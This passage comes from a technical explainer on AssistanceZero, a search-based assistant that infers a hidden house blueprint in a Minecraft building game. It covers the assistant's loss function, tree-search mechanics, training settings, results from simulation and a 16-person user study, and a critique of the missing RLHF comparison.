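- The goal head gives ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 cells, one for each block type, counting air.
- The human action head has the same design as the policy head, but it predicts what the person will do next.

The policy and value heads come from AlphaZero, and the other two supply the missing predictions. The human action head does not receive the blueprint either, so it has to average over everything the person might want:

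$$\hat{p}(a^H \mid h) \approx \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

In the earlier example, the human places stone with probability 0.8 if the goal is a stone house and 0.2 if it is a wooden one. When the two houses are equally likely, a perfect human action head would assign stone a probability of 0.5. Once the probability of the stone house reaches 0.8, the head would assign stone a probability of 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

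### The five-part loss

Training adjusts the network's weights φ to reduce a single loss. Write G_t for the discounted sum of the shared rewards from step t onward. For n steps of play, the loss is

$$
\begin{aligned}
L(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\;&\lambda_{\text{policy}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_t^{\text{MCTS}} \,\|\, \pi^{\phi}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_{\text{value}}\big(\hat{V}^{\phi}(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 \\
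&- \lambda_{\text{goal}} \log \hat{p}^{\phi}(\theta \mid h_t) + \lambda_{\text{prev}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{p}^{\phi}(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat{p}_t(\theta)\big) \\
&- \lambda_{\text{action}} \log \hat{p}^{\phi}(a_t^H \mid h_t)\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

In order, the five terms do the following:

- The policy term, with weight 1, moves the policy head toward the action probabilities that the search produced at that step.
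- The value term, with weight 0.01, penalizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward.
- The goal term, with weight 3, penalizes the goal head for giving the true blueprint a low probability.
- The previous-prediction term penalizes the goal head for moving away from what it predicted when the assistant originally played that step. Its weight rises steadily from 0 to 30 during training.
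- The action term, with weight 1, penalizes the human action head for giving a low probability to what the human model did.

The goal term needs the true blueprint, which the simulator has. Training uses the blueprint only as the correct answer, never as an input to the assistant's network, so the trained assistant can work without it.

The search's choices are a good target for the policy head because they improve on the head's output. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) proves that the share of visits each action receives in AlphaZero's search approximates the solution to an optimization problem that rewards high estimated value and penalizes moving away from the policy the search started from. Training the policy head to match these visit shares gives the next search a better starting policy, which it can improve further.

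This loss also avoids much of PPO's difficulty. The actual rewards, which are noisy, enter only through the value term. The goal head gets a correct answer for all 1,100 cells at every step, even if the assistant is standing still. An assistant that has stopped placing blocks can therefore keep learning what the person wants, and the search will start placing blocks again once the predictions are good enough.

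### Overfitting to recent houses

Laidlaw and colleagues added the previous-prediction term because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. AssistanceZero's data collection probably contributes to this. Training uses 256 parallel games, and each one advances only 64 steps between updates. A 1,500-step episode therefore spans about 23 rounds of training, during which most of the new data comes from the same few hundred houses. The network can start to memorize these houses and make more confident predictions about them than it would about unfamiliar ones.

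The penalty strongly limits how much training on a single cell can change a prediction. Suppose the goal head gave stone a probability of 60% in a cell when the assistant played a certain step, and the blueprint does have stone there. Without the penalty, repeated training on that cell would push the probability toward 100%. With the final weights of 3 and 30, the sum of the two goal-head terms is lowest at about 64%. The head can still learn that stone is common in such places, but it needs many examples. Starting the penalty's weight at 0 avoids holding an untrained network to its first, nearly random predictions.

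### One simulation, step by step

Before each action, AssistanceZero builds a tree in which every node is a possible history. A branch from one node to the next is a pair of actions, one by the assistant and one by the human. Each simulation runs as follows:

1. At the current node, the search selects the assistant action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a^R) + c_{\text{PUCT}}\,\pi^{\phi}(a^R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a^R)}.$$

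2. It draws a human action at random, using the probabilities from the human action head.
3. MBAG's rules give the next state, and the search adds the state and both actions to the history.
4. The search estimates the reward for this step by averaging over the goal belief.
5. If the tree already contains the new history, the simulation continues from there. Otherwise, the search adds it as a new node and runs the network on it to get all four predictions.
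6. The search passes the estimated rewards and the new node's value back along the path, and updates the averages.

Step 1 uses the PUCT rule, the formula piKL also uses, except that the policy head replaces the behavior-cloned policy. As before, Q is an action's average result and N is the number of times it has been tried.

As an invented example, suppose the assistant stands next to a gap in a wall, and the search has run nine simulations. It has tried placing a wooden block in the gap four times, with a Q of 0.5, and waiting five times, with a Q of 0.2. The policy head gave placing a probability of 0.3 and waiting 0.6. With c_PUCT at 1, the scores are

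$$\text{place: } 0.5 + 0.3 \times \frac{\sqrt{9}}{1+4} = 0.68, \qquad \text{wait: } 0.2 + 0.6 \times \frac{\sqrt{9}}{1+5} = 0.50.$$

The search places the block, even though the policy head gave waiting a higher probability. It then draws a human action, and this time the simulated human extends the wall at the other end. The tree doesn't yet contain this pair of actions, so the simulation stops at the new node.

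The reward has two parts. The goal head gives the gap a 75% chance of being wood in the blueprint and a 25% chance of being empty. A correct block earns 1 point and an unwanted one loses 1, so the assistant's block is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The human's block has a 90% chance of being right, which makes it worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The estimated reward is therefore 1.3. If the value head predicts 2.0 for the new node and the discount factor is 0.95, the simulation returns

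$$1.3 + 0.95 \times 2.0 = 3.2.$$

The Q values above were between 0 and 1 because the search rescales them. Like the MuZero algorithm, it maps the lowest result seen at a node to 0 and the highest to 1, so that c_PUCT has a similar effect whatever the size of the rewards. If the results at this node have ranged from 1.6 to 3.6, the earlier Q of 0.5 for placing corresponds to an average result of 2.6. The new result raises that average to 2.72 and the rescaled Q to 0.56. In the eleventh simulation, placing then scores 0.72 and waiting scores 0.52, so the search tries placing again.

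An action that the search has never tried has no average result, so AssistanceZero gives it the average of all the results at that node, which here is 0.33 after rescaling. After the first nine simulations, an untried action would have scored higher than placing if the policy head had given it a probability of more than about 12%.

When all the simulations are finished, the search turns its visit counts into action probabilities:

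$$\pi^{\text{MCTS}}(a^R \mid h) \propto N(h,a^R)^{\tau}.$$

With τ at 1.5, counts of 60, 30 and 10 become probabilities of about 70%, 25% and 5%. During training, the assistant draws its action from these probabilities, and the policy head learns to match them.

### Beliefs that change during the search

The goal head makes new predictions at every node, so a simulated human action changes the simulated belief about the goal. The search can therefore account for the assistant learning more later. Suppose the gap should hold either stone or wood with equal probability, and the right material earns a point while the wrong one loses a point. Placing stone now has an expected reward of 0. But if the person's next block raises the belief in one material to 80%, as in the earlier example, the assistant can then place that material for an expected reward of 0.6, or 0.57 after one step of discounting.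 A planner that kept the belief at 50% would assign no value to staying near the gap.

The search can't look very far ahead because it spreads 100 simulations over many possible actions by two players, and each simulation ends when it tries a new pair of actions. It therefore has to rely on the value head to estimate much of the benefit of waiting for evidence. The value head learns from full episodes how much reward usually follows a given kind of history.

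### A less noisy estimate of the reward

The simplest way to estimate a reward is to average it over the belief at the next node, h′, which already takes the simulated human action into account:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}^{\phi}(\theta \mid h').$$

In MBAG, the reward is the sum of a part R^H earned by the human's action and a part R^R earned by the assistant's. Laidlaw and colleagues use a different belief for each part:

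$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta} R^H(s, a^H; \theta)\, \hat{p}^{\phi}(\theta \mid h') + \sum_{\theta} R^R(s, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}^{\phi}(\theta \mid h).$$

The human's part needs the next belief because the person can see the blueprint. In the earlier example of two equally likely houses, if the simulated human places a stone block, the current belief gives it a 50% chance of being right, as if the person were guessing, so the expected reward is 0. But the person chooses the right material 80% of the time, so the expected reward should be 0.6. The next belief gives this figure because seeing the stone block raises the probability of a stone house to 80%.

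The assistant chooses its action from the history alone, so the action adds no information about the blueprint, and the current belief is enough to estimate its reward. If the assistant places stone elsewhere during the same step, its expected reward is 0. Using the next belief would instead give +0.6 when the simulated human placed stone and −0.6 when it placed wood. These estimates also average to 0, but only over many simulations. After four, the average would typically be off by about 0.3, which could easily change which action looks best.

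The two estimates have the same average only if the network's current belief equals the average of its possible next beliefs, weighted by the predicted probabilities of the human actions that lead to them. Bayes' rule guarantees this equality, but a trained network satisfies it only approximately.

### Choosing an action in two stages

PUCT can neglect block placements because there are thousands of them, a problem it doesn't have in chess. Suppose the policy head gives a total probability of 30% to placing a block, spread evenly over 300 possible placements, and 10% to moving up. Each placement then has a probability of only 0.1%. After 25 simulations, the exploration bonus for an untried placement is 0.005, while the bonus for moving up is still 0.05 after nine tries. If the Q values are similar, the search will keep trying to move up instead of testing a block placement.

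Laidlaw and colleagues therefore divide the choice into two stages. The search first combines the probabilities, Q values and visit counts of the actions within each type, such as waiting, moving up, breaking or placing, and uses the results to choose a type. If it chooses breaking or placing, it applies the same rule again to choose a location and, for placing, a block type. In the example, placing would now be evaluated with its full 30% probability, and its bonus after nine tries would be 0.15.

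Like AlphaZero, AssistanceZero adds random noise to the policy head's probabilities at the root of the tree during training, so that the search sometimes tests actions to which the policy head gives low probability. The noise setting is 0.25 for the type of action, and 10 divided by the number of valid actions for the details. Silver and colleagues similarly scaled AlphaZero's noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

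### Predicting each block separately

The sums over θ above run over about 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, but the search never has to list them. The edit distance between the grid and the blueprint is a sum of separate distances for each cell, so its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[d(s,\theta)] = \sum_{x}\sum_{k} \hat{p}^{\phi}(\theta_x = k \mid h)\, d_x(s_x, k),$$

where x runs over the 1,100 cells, k over the ten block types, and d_x is the number of actions needed to turn the block now in cell x into type k. The goal head's 11,000 probabilities are all that this formula needs. The result is exact even when the cells are strongly related, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

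Predicting each block separately loses information about which blocks go together. Suppose a wall of ten blocks will be all stone or all wood, with equal probability. The goal head can only give each block a 50% chance of being stone. If the assistant builds the whole wall from stone, the expected number of correct blocks is five, whether or not the planner accounts for the blocks matching. But if only a completely correct wall earned a reward, the true chance of earning it would be 50%, while multiplying the separate predictions would give 1 in 1,024. An assistant that relied on those predictions would greatly underestimate the value of building the wall.

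Many real goals resemble the second case. Code may pass a test only if several functions use the same data format, and dinner guests may care more that the plates match than which set they come from. A version of AssistanceZero for such tasks would need a goal head that predicts combinations, or a separate prediction of the reward.

The lost information matters less in MBAG than it might seem, because the goal head uses the whole history. When the person places the first stone block in the wall, the network can raise the probability of stone in the other nine cells at once. A planner that started with ten separate probabilities and updated only the cell where the person built would miss the connection between the cells.

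### Training settings

In each training iteration, the assistant plays 64 steps in each of the 256 games, using the search to choose its actions. The program then pauses the games, stores the new data in a buffer, and trains the network on a random sample from it. When a game ends, a new one begins with another house.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training iterations | 500 |
| Parallel games | 256 |
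| Steps per game in each iteration | 64 |
| Simulations per action | 100 |
| Steps kept in the buffer | 262,144 |
| Steps sampled for training in each iteration | 65,536 |
| Batch size | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.95 |
| c_PUCT | 1 |
| τ | 1.5 |

The buffer holds the last 16 iterations of play, and training uses each step about four times on average. The search performs about 820 million simulations over the roughly 8 million steps of training. AlphaZero's training for chess was far larger, with 44 million games and 800 simulations per move.

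A hundred simulations can be enough to choose among thousands of possible actions because the policy head narrows the choice. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, tested how much search MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, needed during training. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of possible actions. More simulations during training led to much higher scores.

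Laidlaw and colleagues test the assistant with only 20 simulations because one older graphics card, an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, can run about that many at the speed of Minecraft. The instructions for the released code, on PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* page, also turn off the random noise for testing. They suggest a single simulation for computers without a graphics card, which makes the assistant sample its actions directly from the policy head. The released assistant's file is numbered 2,000, so the assistant may have trained for more than the 500 iterations listed in the paper.

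### How it differs from earlier planners

MuZero also learns what its search needs, but it learns much more than AssistanceZero because it searches without the game's rules. Its network turns past observations into a list of numbers and learns how each action changes those numbers and what reward follows. The numbers don't have to correspond to anything in the real game, as long as they lead to good predictions of rewards, values and moves. AssistanceZero uses MBAG's rules to update the grid and learns only the parts that depend on the person. A designer can therefore read its goal belief cell by cell, which wouldn't be possible with MuZero's internal numbers.

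MuZero as published would not fit an assistance game well, because its learned model predicts a single outcome for each action. If a person is equally likely to extend a wall to the left or to the right, the same assistant action can lead to two different states. Schrittwieser and colleagues, who introduced MuZero, left random outcomes to future work and did not directly address games with hidden information. AssistanceZero represents the randomness in the person's behavior by drawing a new human action in each simulation.

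Silver and Veness introduced POMCP, a search algorithm that handles hidden information, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. Like AssistanceZero, it searches a tree of histories. It represents its belief as a collection of complete guesses about the hidden state, called particles. Each simulation picks one particle and treats it as the truth until the simulation ends. After a real action, POMCP runs the particles through a simulator and keeps those that produce the observation it received. Silver and Veness used it in a version of *Pac-Man* with about 10⁵⁶ states, and proved that the search converges to the best policy if the belief is correct.

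In MBAG, each particle would be a complete house. The blueprint never changes during an episode, so POMCP could discard houses and copy the remaining ones, but simulating the game would never produce a new one. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the initial particles would almost certainly not include the true one. Silver and Veness suggest adding noise to particles when too few remain, but changing random blocks would rarely turn one sensible house into another.

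During a simulation, AssistanceZero draws each human action from a prediction that averages over possible houses, instead of picking one house at the start, and then updates the belief. If the predictions were perfect, this would produce the same mixture of simulated histories as drawing a house first. Silver and Veness considered simulating histories directly, but noted that such a simulator is usually slower and harder to write than one that works with states. AssistanceZero avoids this by learning the parts it needs from data. But it loses POMCP's guarantee, which requires a correct belief.

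*BetaZero* (2023) also combines AlphaZero's approach with planning over beliefs, but it updates an explicit belief at each step of the search and gives its network a summary of that belief. These updates add a lot of computation to the search. AssistanceZero replaces them with one run of the network at each new node.

AssistanceZero learns its belief in a way that most closely resembles *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), a method developed for the card game Hanabi. To infer a player's own hidden cards, the exact method considers every hand the player might hold, which becomes impractical as hands grow. Learned belief search instead trains a network to predict the hand from the game's history. With six cards per player, it achieved 76% of the exact method's improvement in score and took 42 seconds per game instead of 1,747. With seven cards, the exact method ran out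 of memory, but learned belief search still ran.

The Hanabi network predicts the cards one after another, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account. The search draws complete hands, and the deck has only one red 5, so separate predictions could produce an impossible hand with two of them. With sequential prediction, MBAG would require 1,100 predictions, one per cell, each time the search drew a house. AssistanceZero doesn't have to do this because its reward estimate never requires a complete house.

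A learned belief can also be inaccurate when play differs from its training data. In Hanabi, the network learned from games played without search. When both players used search, each player's belief was based on wrong assumptions about the other's behavior, and the average score was 24.34, down from 24.48 when only one player searched. Hu and colleagues suggest retraining the belief on games played with search. AssistanceZero does this throughout training, since its data comes from an assistant that uses search.

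Retraining keeps the belief up to date with the assistant's behavior, but the human model stays the same. As Lazarski and Fisac point out, what an action reveals about the goal depends on the whole human policy, including what the person would have done if they had wanted something else. The goal head never applies Bayes' rule explicitly, so a designer can't simply swap in a different human model after training. If the simulated humans always finish the walls before starting the roof, the network will learn to infer from a roof block that the walls are complete. It will then wrongly make the same inference about a person who likes to start with the roof.

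## Testing the trained assistant in simulation and with people

An assistant can score well in training for the wrong reasons. It may have memorized the training houses, or it may have learned to exploit the quirks of one simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their MBAG assistants in three steps:

1. The assistant helps its training human model build houses that it has never seen.
2. It helps other human models with unseen houses.
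3. It helps real people.

Testing in this order saves effort, because an assistant that can't help its own training partner is unlikely to help anyone else. The last test also provides far less data. The AssistanceZero assistant played only 16 games with people, while each main result with the cloned human model comes from 1,000 simulated episodes.

### Scores with the cloned human model

In the first test, the behavior-cloned human model played the person.

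| Assistant | House completed (%) | Human model's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| Best PPO assistant | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2 | 158 | 27.3 |

The published error margins are about 1 point for completion, 3 actions for the human model's work and 1 to 1.5 points for the assistant's share. AssistanceZero leads PPO by much more than any of these margins.

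Alone, the human model completed 70.8% of the house before time ran out. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8%, of which the assistant built 27.0 percentage points and the human model 52.8. About 18 of the assistant's 27 points therefore replaced work the human model would have done itself, and the other 9 were work it would not have finished alone.

The human model took 21% fewer actions, and its contribution to the house fell by 25%. Each action therefore achieved slightly less than before, perhaps because the model used some actions to correct the assistant.

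### Which parts of AssistanceZero mattered

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested AssistanceZero with two parts removed, one at a time. The baseline for these reduced versions is the 25.2% of the house that the full version built in this comparison, not the 27.0% it built in the main test. The error margins are about three times as wide as in the main test, which suggests that this comparison used about a tenth as many episodes.

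Without memory, the assistant's share fell to −0.6%, and the human model needed 192 actions instead of 154. A memoryless assistant can't see the order the person placed the blocks in, or which wall they are working on now. Removing the memory also shrank the network from eight main layers to six, which may account for some of the loss. But the best PPO assistant also had the smaller network, and it built 7.2%.

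The other change removed the penalty that keeps the goal head close to its earlier predictions. The assistant's share fell to 18.1%, and the number of human model actions rose to 167. The 7.1-point drop is barely larger than the combined margin of error of about 6.9 points, so the penalty probably helps, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

Turning off the search during the main test made no difference, because by the end of training the policy head had learned to choose good actions without it. Extra computation before each move in the test therefore can't alone explain why AssistanceZero beat PPO. The result also suggests that search helps mainly by training the policy head. However, the test used a smaller search than training did, with 20 simulations instead of 100, so it may have added little to a policy that had learned from the larger one.

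Laidlaw and colleagues did not train the same network without search, so the evidence that search helps training is indirect. The closest comparison is the PPO assistant that also predicted the blueprint. That assistant's share was only 2.8%.

AssistanceZero trained for about 8.2 million steps and PPO for 4.9 million. AssistanceZero also ran its network well over 100 times as often to choose its training actions, because it uses search. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the two would compare with equal training or equal computation.

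### Scores with other human models

For the study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues used a different AssistanceZero assistant, trained with the piKL-combined human model. In their cross-tests, this assistant reduced the number of actions taken by seven of the eight human models but increased the PPO model's from 389 to 450.

With the piKL-combined model itself, the assistant built 26.0% of the house, almost the same share as the other assistant had built with the clone. Such help gives a slow builder a more complete house, but it mostly reduces the work of a faster builder like the piKL model. The piKL model completed 90.0% of the house alone and 92.6% with help, a difference about as large as the margin of error, while the number of actions it took fell by 27%, from 245 to 179.

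### How the study with people worked

Sixteen people took part, each for a $20 gift card. They read a guide to the controls and then built a house alone for practice. Each person then built the same house four more times:

- alone
- with an SFT assistant, which had learned by imitating a human helper
- with the AssistanceZero assistant
- with an expert human assistant.

Every participant had a different house from the test set. Laidlaw and colleagues note on their project page that none of the assistants, including the human expert, had seen the houses before. Participants could hide the blueprint, display all of it, or display only the blocks they could place at that moment.

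People get better at a house each time they build it, which would favor whichever condition came last. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used a Latin square, an arrangement in which every condition appears equally often in every position. For example, with four conditions A to D, four participants could follow the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. They drew four random starting orders and expanded them to 16, one for each participant, so each condition should have appeared four times in each position.

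A Latin square doesn't necessarily balance which condition comes just before another. In the example, C comes right after B in three of the four orders. If B were a useless assistant and C a mediocre one, C might be rated too highly by comparison. Using four random starting orders reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The participants did not know what kind of assistant they were playing with, or whether the three assistants differed. After each game with an assistant, they rated its overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. They also rated how much they agreed with statements about the assistant, for example that it understood their intentions, that it learned from its mistakes, or that they wanted it to be more active.

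The researchers also counted the place and break actions each person needed to finish the house with the assistant, and divided this by the number they had needed alone. This measure accounts for the assistant's mistakes. Suppose an assistant places 30 correct blocks and 10 unwanted ones. The person saves 30 actions but needs 10 more to break the unwanted blocks, so the count falls by only 20. However, the count leaves out the time people spend walking around, waiting for the assistant or checking its work.

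### What the people's results show

| Assistant | Average helpfulness (1–5) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

AssistanceZero's average rating of 3.1 was 1.4 points above the SFT assistant's and 0.9 below the expert's. In a figure caption, Laidlaw and colleagues call the assistant nearly as helpful as the expert, but in the main text they acknowledge a sizable gap. The main text describes the result more accurately, since 3.1 is only just above the middle of the scale. The confidence interval implies that individual ratings typically differed from the average by about 0.9 points, so a few participants probably gave the assistant a 2 or less.

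People needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a reduction. This is reasonable for an assistant that should save work, but it means a smaller saving can count as significant. With 16 people, the average saving has to be about 1.75 times its standard error, compared with 2.13 times in the more common two-sided test.

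Laidlaw and colleagues plot the average saving in a chart but don't give the number. The reductions of 21% and 27% come from simulated humans, so neither is an estimate of how much work real people saved.

### The foundation, the roof and the correction

Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. After a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would break several others. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this and two other helpful behaviors with recordings, and each behavior depends on a different kind of inference.

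The assistant needs only the outline of the house to dig the foundation, but to continue a roof it has to infer a pattern, including the roof's material and direction, from the first few blocks.

Learning from a correction requires the assistant to change its mind. As an invented example, suppose it has built a fourth row on a wall and thinks there is a 70% chance that the row belongs there. At any given step, the person has a 2% chance of breaking a particular block in that row if the row is unwanted, and a 0.1% chance of breaking it by mistake if the row is correct. When the person breaks the block, Bayes' rule gives

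$$P(\text{row belongs} \mid \text{block broken}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.001}{0.7 \times 0.001 + 0.3 \times 0.02} \approx 0.10.$$

Breaking an unwanted block earns a point, and breaking a correct one loses a point. Before the correction, breaking another block in the row has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Afterward it is about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the assistant should remove the rest of the row.

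AssistanceZero's goal head can learn this pattern from examples. Nobody programmed the response to corrections or gave a special reward for it. The response probably also depends on the human model, since an assistant can learn what a correction means only if its simulated partner makes corrections.

In MBAG, the person can correct the assistant by breaking blocks at any time. In the two-shape example by Lazarski and Fisac, the players can only add blocks and the robot makes the last move, so a person who sees the robot building the wrong shape can't stop it.

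The recordings show that the assistant can behave in these ways, but Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how often it did. The participants' comments are better evidence that the assistant responded to corrections often enough for people to notice.

### Limits of the study

Sixteen people are enough to detect the large difference between the AssistanceZero and SFT assistants, but too few to show whether beginners benefit more than experienced players or how often the assistant makes someone's work harder. Such small studies are common, partly because each person takes part in several conditions. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), 12 people each did a physical task, such as making tea, once without help, once with paper instructions and once with an AI agent.

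The expert's score of 4.0 is based on one helper, whom the paper's acknowledgments name as Micah Carroll. He led the Overcooked-AI study and so knows more than most Minecraft players about how people and AI systems cooperate. A different expert might have scored higher or lower, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that uncertainty.

By the final round, participants had built their house four times. They probably hesitated less and made fewer mistakes than someone building it for the first time. This would make their actions easier to interpret, but it might also leave less for an assistant to improve. The Latin square spreads this practice evenly across the conditions, so the comparison is still fair, but the size of the assistant's benefit may differ for someone building an unfamiliar house.

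MBAG also has no chat. A person who wanted a wooden roof had to start building one, although saying so would have taken a few seconds. This limited the human expert too, so 4.0 may underestimate how helpful an expert could be if they could talk with the person. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives some idea of what speech can add. Its assistant learned to ask people what they wanted. It produced results closer to what they intended than the untrained version did, and people answered fewer questions, an average of 2.8 instead of 4.9.

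Participants used each assistant for only one house, and opinions can change with longer use. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), people working under time pressure received alerts from one of two assistants and judged whether each alert had helped. Over 20 scenes, ratings of the better assistant stayed stable while ratings of the other declined. Helpfulness ratings alone may also be insufficient, because people in that study did not find the task significantly less demanding or less frustrating with the assistant they rated higher.

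Longer use could also help an assistant that keeps learning about its user. Gensyn, a company that runs a computing network for AI training, presents one in *Introducing BlockAssist*. This public Minecraft assistant has the same setup as AssistanceZero and trains further on recordings of each user's games. Gensyn reports no measurements of how much the further training helps.

### Signs of a bad assistant

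The failed assistants suggest what to look for in tests:

- **Inaction.** The assistant's share of the house is close to zero, and the person does as much work as they would alone. Most of the PPO assistants failed in this way.
- **Repeatedly placing and breaking the same block.** The assistant looks busy but makes no progress. A designer can detect this by comparing its number of place and break actions with the net change in distance to the goal.
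- **Work that the person has to undo.** The worst PPO assistant had a share of −14.4%, and the pair completed only 62.4% of the house, less than the human model completed alone.
- **Committing too early or too late.** Zhang and colleagues point out that a helper that infers the goal late has little time to be useful, while one that commits early to a wrong goal can cost the person a lot of time.
- **Resisting or interrupting the person.** In the robot-arm study by Fu and colleagues, users complained that one of the rival systems "often resisted their inputs" and that another kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal.
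- **Taking over work without speeding it up.** The assistant builds a large share of the house, but the pair progresses no faster than the person would alone.

The assistant's share of the house is therefore a poor measure by itself, and a designer should report it alongside the pair's total progress, the time taken and the person's own actions. The designer can also count how often the person breaks a block that the assistant placed. Some of these breaks would be the person's mistakes, but the count would show how much of their effort goes into correcting the assistant's work.

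## Comparison with imitation-trained assistants, and the missing RLHF test

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not train or test an RLHF assistant in MBAG. They compared AssistanceZero with two imitation-trained assistants, modeled on the pretraining and SFT stages of chatbot training. The results show that AssistanceZero beats imitation in MBAG, but not how it would compare with RLHF.

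### Two assistants that learned by imitation

The pretrained assistant is a recurrent network that predicts what a builder would do next. Laidlaw and colleagues generated its training data by having the BC-combined human model build houses from the training set in 10,000 episodes. They then removed the blueprints from the recordings and trained the network to predict the builder's actions. The human model had seen the blueprints, so its actions still carried information about the houses, much as published code reflects what its programmers wanted it to do.

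During play, the assistant samples its actions at a temperature of 0.3, which means raising each predicted probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescaling. Probabilities of 60% and 40% become about 79% and 21%, so the assistant mostly takes actions it is confident about. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the assistant to GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of a programmer's code. Accurately predicting a person's next action doesn't always help them, which is a weakness of this approach. If a person is about to place the next block in a wall, the most likely prediction is that same block, but a good helper might start on the opposite wall.

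The SFT assistant starts from the pretrained network and learns to imitate the expert helper in the nine assisted episodes. Because nine episodes are so few, the training settings matter a great deal, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations:

- three sets of starting weights
- five lengths of training
- three learning rates
- three sampling temperatures
- data augmentation on or off
- dropout on or off.

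Each resulting assistant played 100 episodes with the BC-combined human model, and the best 20 then played 1,000 each, so choosing the settings took 74,000 episodes. The winner was the assistant that built the largest share of the house.

### Results with the piKL human model

In the final comparison, the piKL-combined model played the person.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Human model's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant (%) |
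|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 ± 0.8 | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8 ± 0.7 | 240 ± 4 | 2.3 ± 0.5 |
| SFT | 90.4 ± 0.7 | 241 ± 4 | 2.9 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 ± 2.4 | 179 ± 11 | 26.0 ± 3.3 |

The imitation-trained assistants saved the human model an average of four or five actions, a difference within the margin of error. AssistanceZero saved it 66 actions. Fine-tuning on the expert's recordings added only 0.6 percentage points to the pretrained assistant's share.

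Participants rated the expert above AssistanceZero, so the expert's behavior was a good example to copy. The recordings were hard to learn from because they show what the expert did but not what the expert had inferred about the house. An imitator has to work out those inferences from the actions in nine episodes.

### How fair the comparison is

AssistanceZero trained for about 8.2 million steps with the true blueprint as a label, whereas the SFT assistant learned to help from nine recordings and never received a blueprint.

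AssistanceZero did not have more human data, however. Its human model came from the same 18 episodes that indirectly supplied the pretraining data, and AssistanceZero made no direct use of the expert's actions. Its advantage was that it could practice for millions of steps using a human model and a reward function, which is much of the method's appeal. A designer with a simulator and a reward function would have little reason to rely on nine recordings alone.

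The comparison still doesn't show which part of that practice mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues did not report testing an assistant that learns to predict the blueprint from the 10,000 simulated episodes, then places a block wherever it is confident enough, with no reinforcement learning. If such an assistant built 20% of the house, most of AssistanceZero's lead would come from the blueprint labels.

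AssistanceZero also had the advantage of playing with its training partner, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues had tuned the SFT assistant with the slower BC-combined model. This probably explains little of the gap, because the real participants also strongly preferred AssistanceZero, and neither assistant had trained with them.

### Why there was no RLHF assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues give three reasons for stopping at SFT. One is that RLHF usually trains a single agent, whereas MBAG has two players. But their method fixes the human model, which leaves a single-agent problem. An RLHF assistant could train in the same simulator with the same human model, and only the source of the reward would change.

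In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues had already used RLHF with a human partner. They trained an agent to carry out spoken-style requests in a simulated house, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub. During training, the agent acted freely while they replayed the recorded behavior of the person making the requests, so that behavior couldn't change in response to the agent, as it can with MBAG's human models.

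Another reason is that single actions are hard to judge. RLHF for chatbots typically has raters compare two replies to the same conversation. The equivalent in MBAG would be comparing two actions at the same moment, but more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater can't easily say whether moving left is better than moving up.

This is a good objection to rating single actions, but RLHF doesn't require that. Abramson and colleagues had raters watch five-minute episodes and mark moments when the agent made progress or went backward, which took an average of 14 marks per episode. They then trained a network to give each moment t a score U(t), based on everything that had happened up to then. If a rater marked progress between an earlier moment t and a later moment t′, training pushed up the probability

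$$P(t' \text{ is better than } t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(U(t) - U(t')\big)}.$$

The agent's reward at each step was the change in score, U(t+1) − U(t). MBAG's reward has the same form, since it is the change in distance to the blueprint. Nobody has to judge whether a step to the left is good, because reinforcement learning can credit the step with the later gain if it leads to a useful block.

The last reason is that, for language models, SFT alone often comes close to RLHF. But chatbots already know a lot about language and tasks before SFT, while the SFT assistant in MBAG could barely help. In the simulated house, which resembles MBAG more than a chatbot does, adding RLHF to imitation helped. The agent's success rate on one object-placing task roughly doubled, and an RLHF agent did better than an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. In live sessions, the RLHF agent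 succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% as often as people in the same role.

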